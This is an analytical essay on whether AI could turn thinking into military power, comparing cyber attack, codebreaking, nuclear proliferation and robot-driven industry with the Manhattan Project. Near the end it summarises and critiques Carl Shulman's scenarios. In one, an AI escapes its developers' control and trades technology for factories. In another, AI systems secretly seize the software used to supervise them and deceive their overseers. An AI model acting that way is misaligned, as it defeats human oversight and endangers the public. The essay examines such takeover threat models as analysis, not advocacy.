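The absence of defenders probably matters most, because a security team that notices an intruder can cut off the intruder's access, and 15 hours gives the team time to notice. The safeguards protect less than they seem to, because attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the easier range from April, open models were only about seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

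AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

The $168 is a marginal cost, like the cost of one more bomb once Oak Ridge and Hanford were running. It excludes the chips, data centres and electricity that OpenAI needed to train the model. So cyber attack also depends on heavy industry, but companies built that industry to sell AI to the public, and an attacker can use it without building any of it. Outsiders could not pay to use K-25, the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge.

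### What has happened outside the laboratory

Real attacks have so far changed less than the test results might suggest. In early November the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Software makers were finding far more flaws than before, and the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks using such flaws.

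Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of these attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers were working faster and more cheaply against organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

The NCSC reacted more strongly to the Zero Energy result, titling its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two views are compatible, since the attacks the NCSC had seen in the autumn mostly relied on cheap models and existing tools.

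The thousand Linux fixes also show why attackers may not keep their advantage. A company can use the same models to find flaws in its own software, and once it fixes a flaw, nobody can exploit it on updated machines. Defenders can't protect a city from an atomic bomb in this way. However, organisations that are slow to install updates stay exposed.

### Codebreaking

Codebreaking is the oldest example of a weapon made mostly by thinking, but it has often needed a lot of labour too. Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park, had nearly 9,000 staff by early 1945, about 50% more than Los Alamos had that April. A few mathematicians worked out the methods, which Ord would call insight, and then machines and large numbers of clerks did the grind of repeating them every day. Even so, Bletchley needed nothing on the scale of Oak Ridge.

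In late 2026 AI models produced two separate sets of results in this field, and their practical effects differ.

The first concerns lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by one of its models, on some lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the current American standards. Breaking them this way would take vastly more computation than attacks that were already infeasible. The panel wrote that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

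The attack implies that enlarging each structured component of these standards would increase security against quantum computers much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The existing standards are instead strengthened by adding more components of the same size. The panel expects the attack to improve, but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten systems in use. The panel also found that other results from the same work strengthen the case for less structured lattice systems.

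The American standards agency NIST (2026) assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic itself said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

This attack needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, and even that would not be enough unless the attack required far less computation. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum of 1940 similarly described a bomb that nobody had the plant to make.

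The other set of results may matter sooner because it concerns cryptography that the internet uses now. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a separate notice that day, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" (quoted in The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*). The two statements may refer to different periods, but the agencies have not explained the difference.

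Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that researchers at each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies are not publishing their methods and have not named the systems affected, so outsiders cannot judge how much computing an attack would take.

Replacing cryptography takes much longer than finding these weaknesses did. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to finish moving to quantum-resistant systems by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Some organisations will have to replace hardware. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and changing the system now will not protect messages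 already copied.

In codebreaking, the defender can end up doing the slow, expensive work, whereas the country that wanted the atomic bomb had to do that work itself.

### The weapons compared

The entries below are rough, and the ones on strategic effect describe only what has happened so far.

| Weapon | Industry needed | Thinking needed | Time to build | Strategic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
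| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Very large, mostly plants for bomb material | Large, though only about 9% of the cost | Just under three years | Destroyed two cities; Japan surrendered within days |
| Nuclear delivery systems | Larger still over the Cold War | Large, mostly engineering | About four years for the B-29, from design to combat | Made the nuclear threat lasting and hard to stop |
| Biological weapons | Moderate: laboratories and production sites | Large, much of it practical skill | Years to decades in state programmes | No clear case of coercion |
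| Cyber attack | Little for the attacker, if a capable AI model already exists | Nearly all of the work | Hours or days in tests; often months for human teams | Sabotage, theft and disruption |
| Codebreaking | Computers, and for some attacks a large quantum computer | Nearly all of the work at first, then routine labour | Months or years | Helps armed forces and spies |

An unusually large share of the atomic bomb's cost went on a few kilograms of material. Aircraft, missiles and submarines also need large factories, but no single ingredient dominates their cost in the same way. The exceptions are cyber attack and codebreaking, which need less industry because they can depend mostly on an idea.

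### Has a cyber attack ever coerced a state?

No cyber attack has clearly forced a government to give up something important. Stuxnet came closest to having the effect of a bombing raid. This computer worm, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. It accepted limits only in 2015, after years of economic sanctions and negotiation.

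Attacks on Ukraine were similarly limited. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers, but the power companies restored it within hours. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. Ukraine did not change its policy towards Russia after either attack, and Russia later invaded with tanks and missiles.

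Cyber damage is usually temporary, and cyber weapons make poor threats. Truman could announce the atomic bomb on the day of the Hiroshima bombing, and Japan could not use the information to protect its cities. But a government that reveals how it could shut down an enemy's power grid helps the enemy fix the flaw. If it reveals nothing, the enemy may not believe the threat.

Codebreaking is even less suited to threats, because it works only while the enemy trusts its codes. Britain kept Bletchley Park's success secret until the 1970s. The intelligence helped ships avoid submarines and generals plan battles, but Britain still needed the ships and the armies.

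Nearly all of this record comes from before AI models could carry out such attacks alone. Human hackers are scarce, so past attacks hit a few targets at a time. At $168 per AI run, a million dollars would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. An attack on thousands of networks at once might do damage faster than repair crews could fix it. Nobody knows how a government would respond to losing electricity, banks and communications for weeks.

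Not all 6,000 attempts would succeed, because real networks differ from one another, many have people watching them, and the first few intrusions would warn the other networks' defenders. The attacker would also have to keep the systems down. A victim with nuclear weapons could still threaten to use them, because nuclear forces are among the systems governments try hardest to protect from such attacks.

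## Can AI shrink the industry that a nuclear programme needs today?

AI could probably save a nuclear programme some time and let it do without some specialists, but there is no good public evidence that it reduces the plant needed to make fissile material. The gas centrifuge has already shrunk that plant so much that one making enough material for a bomb a year could fit in a school cafeteria. AI would matter if it shrank the plant further or helped more countries build centrifuge plants this small.

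### Material and know-how

Ian Stewart, who runs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thinks AI will not help any state build a bomb it could not otherwise have built. According to Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), his reasons are that AI cannot create fissile material from nothing and that nobody has shown that language models can pass on the tacit knowledge needed to make a weapon.

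AI cannot create uranium, but it might still shrink the industry a nuclear programme needs by helping a country build and run its machines. The centrifuge could not create uranium either, yet it made enrichment plants smaller.

The second reason could become outdated. In *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, Stewart (2024) treated tacit knowledge as an open question that needed much more work. He found that the language models of the time could not produce working engineering designs, but warned that such limits might disappear quickly. He expected AI to help mainly with computer simulation, and thought it might soon diagnose manufacturing faults from photographs and video. Visiting specialists now do some of that work, so AI that did it well would weaken the second reason.

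### Four kinds of help

Weapon design was never the expensive part of a nuclear programme, so AI can save the least there. In the 1960s, the three young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design on paper. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, are more worried. In their worst case, AI systems rival whole teams of weapon designers within a few years, and simulations replace some of the tests that other countries might notice. But a faster design team would still have to wait for its uranium or plutonium, as the designers of the Hiroshima bomb did.

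Process engineering, the work of getting a plant running and keeping it running, looks more promising. Better analysis might have solved some of the chemical problems at South Africa's enrichment plant. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) described how AI could predict equipment failures and tune production if it had data from the machines involved. A country has that data only once it is running a plant.

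General-purpose AI may partly get round this problem. Allison and Herzog point out that no company has a commercial reason to build software for a bomb programme. But companies train their models across mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, some of which are also useful in nuclear work. The argument is reasonable, though nobody has measured how much general-purpose AI would help a real plant.

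AI has not yet been shown to shorten construction. Global Security Review reports that AI might improve the schedules and supply chains of small civil reactors, but gives no example of a reactor finished sooner. Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that knowing something of the American centrifuge work would save two or three years, which is a rough guide to how much time advice can save. AI that supplied the same knowledge might save about as much. It could save more if it also solved new problems as they came up, but builders would still have to pour the concrete and wait for equipment.

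AI could help states hide nuclear programmes and help others detect them. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing and computer-controlled machine tools, combined with AI, to let a state make parts it would otherwise have to import. This would make its programme harder to detect, because suspicious imports are one way programmes are discovered. The organisation that monitors the world for nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is also adopting AI. Early attempts to spot nuclear plants automatically from their heat in satellite images have shown promise, but disguising the plants makes this much harder.

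There is better evidence for detection than for AI-assisted hiding, because inspectors have working tools, while AI-assisted hiding is still a prediction. This is partly unavoidable, since a successfully hidden programme leaves no public evidence. Inspectors also face a political obstacle that a secret programme does not, because states have been reluctant, according to Global Security Review, to let the IAEA use algorithms whose conclusions cannot be explained.

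### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog model this contest mathematically. They score would-be nuclear states on their ability to evade detection (*P*) and everyone else on their ability to detect them (*D*). Their Relative Advantage Index is *P* − *D*. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30, in line with the common view that detection is well ahead.

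*P* then rises along an S-shaped curve, in which *g* is the rate of growth and *t* is the time in years:

*P* = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−*gt*))

Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to upgrade their monitoring after a shock, such as the 1991 discovery of Iraq's secret programme. In the standard scenarios, *D* rises by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In the "moonshot" scenarios, governments invest early, and *D* rises by 12 points in year one, 10 in year three and 10 in year six.

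The index determines the chance of catching a secret attempt:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

This works almost like a switch. The chance is 89% when the detectors lead by five points and 21% when they trail by five. (The moonshot scenarios replace 0.4 with 0.6, which makes the switch sharper still.)

Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten capable countries has a 0.5% chance of making an attempt in any year, so attempts begin at a combined rate of 5% a year. In scenarios they call opportunistic, the rate rises to as much as four times that level once the ability to hide an attempt far exceeds the ability to detect one.

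They ran the model at three speeds. In the slowest, the technology that helps hide a programme doubles every three years at first, roughly the pace of 3D printing. The middle speed is based on the 25 months between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. The fastest assumes a doubling every seven months, as has happened with some AI capabilities. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. The crossover dates for the two faster speeds follow from the formulas.

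| Doubling time | Hiding overtakes standard detection after | Standard detection | Moonshot detection | Standard, opportunistic | Moonshot, opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection works well if AI improves slowly or moderately. At the fastest speed, such spending delays the crossover by only about four months, so they think governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

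Allison and Herzog present the model as a way of organising the argument, not as a forecast. That caution is necessary because most of the results follow directly from the starting assumptions. The model always leaves a 10% chance of detection, so if the rate of attempts stays at 5% a year, the expected number of undetected attempts is about 0.045 for each year after the crossover. Over a decade this can't exceed 0.45, which corresponds to a 36% chance of at least one undetected attempt. The fastest scenario, at 33%, is already close to that limit. The jump to 76% comes from letting the rate of attempts quadruple, an assumption they say is based on plausibility rather than precedent.

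The crossover is also built in, because every version of *P* heads towards 120 while *D* never rises above 82. Hiding therefore always overtakes detection eventually, and AI affects only the date. Even the "under 1%" result depends on the ten-year cutoff. At the slowest speed, hiding would overtake moonshot detection about four months after that cutoff.

The ceiling of 120 is meant to represent the limits that physics and materials place on a programme. The ceiling could bring Stewart's argument into the model, but 120 is far too high to do so. With a ceiling below 50, hiding would not overtake detection at any speed, but Allison and Herzog tested only ceilings between 100 and 140.

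The speeds have a similar weakness, because they come from 3D printing and general AI progress rather than from measurements of a weapons programme. AI's abilities might well double every seven months without making an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide.

By Allison and Herzog's own equations, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would cut the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios by about 6%, not by half as they write. Wider environmental sampling, which they recommend as a way to raise that minimum, may still be worthwhile, but their model supports it much less strongly than they suggest.

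### Terrorists, small states and large ones

A terrorist group is very unlikely to have an enrichment plant, so AI that helps run one would be of little use to it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) treat access to nuclear material as the main barrier for such groups. They think a group probably couldn't build a modern weapon but might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. If so, AI advice on design would add little to the danger.

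They worry more that AI could help a group plan theft or sabotage by piecing together scattered public information about nuclear sites. The specialists they consulted expected AI to speed up existing kinds of attack rather than create new ones, and some doubted that the newest models add much to older ways of searching large amounts of data. At the most dangerous sites, attackers would probably still have to get past the guards and barriers in person.

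The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reached much the same view from the same workshops. The Forum is the industry body of the leading AI developers and paid for the workshops, so it had an interest in the outcome. But nuclear specialists held that material was the main barrier long before the workshops. A bigger limitation is that the workshops started from this belief and did not test it. They excluded weapon development because studying it would have required classified information.

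A small state is different because it can try to make its own material. It may also lack engineers, as Iraq did in the 1980s, and AI could fill some of the gaps. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, doubts that this will be easy, since complicated technology and weak institutions slowed earlier nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it well. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing enthusiasts became the core of military drone operations.

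The comparison with Ukraine's drone enthusiasts works better for skills than for plants, because the enthusiasts could buy their drones, while an enrichment plant can't be bought ready-made. AI would also do little to reduce the political interference that Hymans blamed for failed projects.

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) takes a position between Stewart's and the worst case. It calls the material obstacles considerable and lists precision manufacturing, delivery systems and testing alongside fissile material. Shaw, Herzog and Potter expect AI to be more useful to technically advanced countries stuck on particular problems than to a weak state or a terrorist group hoping for a "bomb in a cave". Herzog co-wrote both this article and the model, so the two are not independent, but the article puts more weight on industry than the model does.

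A large industrial state could make the most use of AI because it has the factories, trained staff and decades of records. Shaw and colleagues suggest that specially built AI might help nuclear-armed states design more sophisticated warheads. Anthropic says its plans to work with the US Department of Energy include giving its model Claude access to fifty years of the department's research. Those plans concern scientific research in general, but few governments have such an archive.

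Such a state also needs help least. Allison and Herzog count about ten technically advanced countries that already understand the whole process of making nuclear material and have chosen not to build a bomb. AI might shorten the work if one of them changed its mind, but the decision would depend mainly on its security and politics.

### Safeguards on nuclear knowledge

AI developers have begun to screen conversations about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American warheads. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the agency supplied a list of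 warning signs and the developers tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts.

The software sorted 96% of the test questions correctly, or all but about a dozen. Anthropic has used it on real conversations with Claude, says early results are good, and has promised to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The test shows that software can tell a student's question from a suspicious one fairly reliably, but not how much a determined state could learn by asking many innocent-looking questions or by using another company's AI.

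Open-weight models are the obvious gap in AI safeguards. Lackner and Kara warn that malicious users can easily disable them on a model they have downloaded. Stewart made a similar point in 2024 and added that classifiers may miss questions in less widely spoken languages. Partly for this reason, Lackner and Kara expect most of the burden to fall on the people who guard nuclear sites.

Secrecy makes it hard for developers to do more. The Frontier Model Forum explains that companies without classified information struggle to design realistic tests or decide what level of ability is dangerous. It suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models, and it plans to develop shared tests that don't need secret information. Progress has been faster on chemical and biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*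 (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that several developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons.

In April 2026 more than 100 specialists from governments, universities and AI companies met at Asilomar in California to discuss nuclear and biological risks. The organisers then published seven non-binding principles in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). One is that developers should check before releasing a model whether it lowers the practical barriers to making weapons. Another is that inspectors should protect their own AI tools so that nobody can use them to learn how to avoid detection.

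The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without a consensus document. According to Shaw and colleagues, negotiators had already removed every mention of AI from the draft.

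## Could superior thinking alone win military power?

A superior thinker would need factories to make nearly any kind of weapon that has decided a war, so it would have to build some or gain access to someone else's. People who argue about AI and military power mostly disagree about how long that would take.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things much faster than people can. A year or two into this process, Cotra thinks, they would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Written out in steps, with the military conclusion that some people draw, the argument is:

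1. Companies automate AI research, and AI soon becomes far better than human experts.
2. Computers can run vast numbers of these AI workers.
3. The main thing holding back new technology is a shortage of very capable workers.
4. So new technologies, including decisive weapons, would arrive within a year or two.
5. So whoever controls the AI workers could overpower everyone else.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, takes the other side. His argument is about economic growth rather than weapons:

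1. Making anything new takes materials and repeated trials as well as a design.
2. It also takes the cooperation of people who can obstruct it.
3. People together already have more brainpower than ever before, so a lack of brainpower is not what limits growth.
4. So far more intelligence would not by itself cause explosive growth.

The two arguments contradict each other at the third step. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, but is unsure whether enough capable workers could then produce the technologies in a couple of years.

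Fukuyama overstates the need for testing. He writes that no amount of superintelligence could simulate how objects behave in the material world, but the designers of the Hiroshima bomb were confident enough in their calculations to use it untested. The plutonium bomb did need a test, and nobody predicted that xenon would shut down the first Hanford reactor. How much testing a machine needs depends on how well people already understand the physics.

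His example of obstruction is a city water system. Engineers know how to build one, but residents don't want to pay for it, workers fear for their jobs and criminal gangs profit from the shortage. A wartime government can override much of this resistance, as the American government did when it made employers release their machinists. A decisive weapon also doesn't require explosive growth, since the Manhattan Project took only about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year.

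### How hard would each technology be?

Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes that a few researchers fill the gap in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, for example a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onward.
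2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they can control.
3. Work out how much time, or what resources, such an AI would need to produce it.

Researchers can then change the assumptions and see how much the answer changes. The Manhattan Project allows a rough version of this exercise for a weapon that was actually built. If the thinking had been free and instant, the government would still have paid more than four fifths of the cost and waited at least 40% as long.

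Epoch AI offers two counterexamples to sceptics' claim that working out future machines on paper never succeeds. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could go fast enough for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years in advance. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes, and that a list of failed predictions might look much worse.

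These examples support the method but count against Cotra's timetable. Tsiolkovsky had the right equation and the right kind of fuel four decades before the first rocket reached space. That rocket was a V-2, from a programme that cost Germany about two billion marks. Much of the delay came from lack of money and interest, so a determined government could have shortened it, but only by paying for the engines, factories and test flights.

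A second objection is that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own. Epoch AI answers that researchers can start by considering a billion AI workers who only match the best human experts. If those workers could build a technology within a few years, cleverer ones could too. Showing that they would fail does not prove that cleverer ones would also fail, but it does help both sides identify which abilities to argue about.

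### Building industry with robots

The most direct way for AI to get industry is to build it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast this could happen. The estimate starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. An AI that can do every remote job could also control a robot. If the robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

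The economy could then manufacture its own workers. Today, building many more factories would achieve little because nobody would be free to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could put nearly all its output into more machines, including more robots.

Binder calculated the resulting growth from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each one holds. Reduced to a single industry, the calculation is

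doubling time ≈ 0.69 × *v* ÷ *s*

where *s* is the share of output that goes into new capacity and *v* is the number of years of output that the capacity costs. If *s* is 1 and *v* is about 1.4, output doubles every year. The full calculation also gives roughly a year, or 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output. Allowing for construction delays keeps the figure well under two years, and giving up fossil fuels brings it closer to two.

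Binder's figures assume no new technology or better management, so they are a fair answer to anyone who thinks an industrial boom would need miraculous inventions. But they describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the existing economy to take several years to double its production after AGI arrives, because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

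Denain and Rivière (2026) examine that slow start in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and imagine that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to attract almost unlimited demand. Building a new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and usually more than two years in Western countries, though converting a car plant can take less than a year.

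Most parts of a humanoid robot would not limit production, but the precision reducer would. This is a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of the type used in robots' thighs each year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so current output caps production at 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly make 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million.

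Carl Shulman, an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, described a much faster expansion in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He proposed converting the car industry to making robots, as the United States converted its factories in the Second World War. The industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, and he estimated that the same mass of machinery would amount to a billion human-sized robots.

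If gears limit robot production, mass is the wrong measure. A billion robots of the design Denain and Rivière used would need six billion thigh reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Shulman assumes better designs and expert AI supervision at every step, while Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out AI management and robots that build robots. These differences explain part of the gap between the estimates. But even very good managers would need time to increase gear factories' output 2,000-fold.

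| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Output of a fully automated economy | About 1 year | Production methods of 2017 |
| Binder | Electricity generation just after AGI arrives | About 4 years, then 2 | Few robots at the start |
| Shulman | Robots and the factories that make them | Under a year, then months | AI designs and runs everything |
| Denain and Rivière | Production of four-legged robots | 5 to 8 months | Human managers and a wartime scale of demand |
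| Denain and Rivière | Production of drones, robot arms and wheeled robots | 10 to 16 months | The same |

The short doubling times in the last two rows are less remarkable than they look. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months, and tank production grew faster still. Human managers did this by converting car factories and other existing plants, so the growth could not have lasted long. Production of a few goods can grow very quickly by taking resources from the rest of the economy, but a whole economy cannot grow that way.

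Binder thinks industrial capacity still determines military power, and that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This is true once the boom is under way, but at the start, when electricity takes four years to double, a two-year lead would give a country only about 40% more electricity. A rival would therefore have some years to copy the technology or react in other ways before the lead became overwhelming.

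Binder agrees with Cotra that AI could transform the world quickly, but also with Fukuyama that somebody has to make physical objects. He argues that the country with the best AI would have an advantage because it would have the most factories.

### Getting other people to build it

Robots would be scarce at first, but human labor is plentiful. Shulman suggested that AI could direct workers through a phone and a headset, so that people with no training could do skilled work. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could move into factories and construction.

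At Oak Ridge, calutron operators who did not know what the machines were for outproduced the physicists in test runs, which suggests that good instructions and well-designed controls can replace a lot of understanding. Better instruction would have done less about the high turnover of construction workers at Hanford. An AI coach could have helped train replacement electricians, but it could not have housed them or made them stay.

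A thinker who needs other people's labor on a large scale also has to persuade whoever employs them. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the second half of Patel's interview, Shulman imagined AI that had escaped its developers' control offering advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for sites and workers. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman answered that each government might fear that another would accept first.

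The Manhattan Project's physicists are a useful comparison because they owned no factories. They had an idea, and the government put DuPont, Union Carbide and other large companies to work on it. Their case shows how much industry a few people can mobilize with a good argument, and it is the best historical evidence for the bargaining route.

It also shows how much the route depends on other people's consent. More than three years passed between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's approval of the full-scale plan, and by then the United States had the British calculations and had been at war for a year. The project also needed DuPont to overcome its doubts, the Treasury to lend its silver, and the electricians' union to help find workers. A more persuasive advocate might have saved some of that time. But the physicists were asking their own government for help against a common enemy, a far easier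 request than the one Shulman imagined.

The Manhattan Project's physicists did not control the bomb. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* describes the Franck Report, in which a group of scientists at Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily. The government, which had supplied the plants, used it anyway. An AI that bargained for factories could likewise have no control over the weapons they produced, unless it also controlled the machines inside them.

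The US government hired hundreds of thousands of people to build the bomb, and most of them did not know what they were building. This helps Shulman's case. But Roosevelt and Groves knew, and companies and workers cooperated because they trusted the government. A hostile AI would have to deceive the people at the top as well.

### Taking industry, or managing without it

Shulman thinks such deception is possible if computer security fails. In this scenario, AI systems secretly gain control of the software that people use to supervise them. Rival countries, each afraid of falling behind, keep building robots and automated weapons that they believe they control. They discover that they have lost control when the machines ignore an order. People have already built the factories and connected them to the AI, so it doesn't have to conquer them.

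Thinking would contribute most to winning military power if an AI could take over a largely automated economy or army, but people would have to build one first, and no country has yet. Every safeguard would also have to fail at the same time. At least early on, people would still have some weapons and machinery that no computer controls, and they could use these against the data centres.

Seizing industry by force is more familiar. The Soviet Union could take uranium and specialists from Germany in 1945 only because the Red Army had already won. A thinker without an army would need to break into computers, which AI can now do cheaply in tests, but a break-in gives control only of what those computers run. It could not have supplied K-25's barriers before factories had made them.

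The remaining option is to choose methods that need little industry. Shulman expects AI to favour these at first because a software improvement makes every existing chip more useful at once, while a better chip design helps only after factories have made the new chips. The same reasoning suggests that cyber and biological attacks would come before missiles or robot armies, though neither kind of attack has yet clearly forced a government to give way.

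AI could also make existing weapons more effective. Shulman points to the American wars against Iraq, where he recalls a loss ratio of about 100 to 1 in the opening battles, largely because American weapons were better aimed. Better software might give a country that already has aircraft and missiles a similar advantage without a new factory, although the American weapons came from the largest arms industry in the world. Patel objected that the United States still failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan with far better technology. Shulman replied that the United States had destroyed any fixed target it wanted to but had failed to control people, partly because it accepted legal and moral limits.

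### Where the Manhattan Project is a poor guide

Martin and Halina wrote their essay, in about 2019, against people who wanted a "Manhattan Project for AI". They gave five reasons why building AI is unlike building the bomb:

- Physicists had worked out most of the necessary science before 1942, while nobody has an agreed theory of intelligence.
- The bomb was a clearly defined problem, and the test in New Mexico proved that the project had solved it. Researchers do not agree on how they would recognise general intelligence.
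- Refugees from Europe had joined a strong generation of American physicists, and the war put nearly all of them to work on one goal. AI experts work for competing companies.
- No government would concentrate so much money on a single project in peacetime.
- Fear of a German bomb gave the scientists an urgency that AI researchers lack.

The reason about money holds up least well today. Epoch AI projects that the largest cloud computing companies will make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026, mostly from private funds. That is roughly eighteen times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, which was a little over $40 billion in today's prices, though the companies' spending is spread across many projects and not all of it is on AI.

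The first reason is slightly overstated. Martin and Halina say the project needed very little new nuclear physics. But xenon poisoning and the spontaneous fission of reactor-made plutonium were both discoveries in nuclear physics, and either could have prevented Hanford's plutonium from being used in the war.

These objections concern a project to build AI, and some have a different effect when the question is whether AI could build weapons. If the bomb's science was mostly ready in 1942, the project's accounts understate how much thinking a completely new weapon would need. More thinkers would help more with a weapon whose principles nobody knows, such as one based on molecular nanotechnology, than they would have helped Groves. But nobody can say what factories such a weapon would need, which is why Epoch AI wants estimates for particular technologies.

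Capable AI might remove the objection about expertise. The United States needed a wave of refugees and a war to gather its physicists in one effort. A company or government with such AI could run more copies and give them all the same task.

Martin and Halina suggest comparing AI with the electrical grid instead. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, people argued over who should control it, and its effects were large but spread out. The comparison fits how AI has entered the economy so far. It is less useful for understanding military power, because a government can use a general technology for war whenever it chooses, as the United States did when it used the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams to power Oak Ridge.

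### Construction that rivals can see

Germany had no satellites and could not fly over Tennessee, which gave the Manhattan Project an advantage that a large weapons programme would lack today. People in Knoxville saw trainloads of material arriving, but no enemy could bomb the site.

Even a private research group can now find large construction sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, building permits, company statements and sometimes drone or thermal images. Epoch AI can estimate a site's computing power from its visible cooling equipment. It thinks about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI also tracks sites outside the United States, and its *AI data centers* includes an estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia.

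A country that tried to turn better AI into overwhelming industry would therefore give its rivals months or years of warning. They might respond with sanctions, sabotage, an arms build-up or, in the worst case, an attack. Shulman made a related point about AI acting on its own: there are a limited number of giant server farms, their locations are known, and people could physically destroy them.

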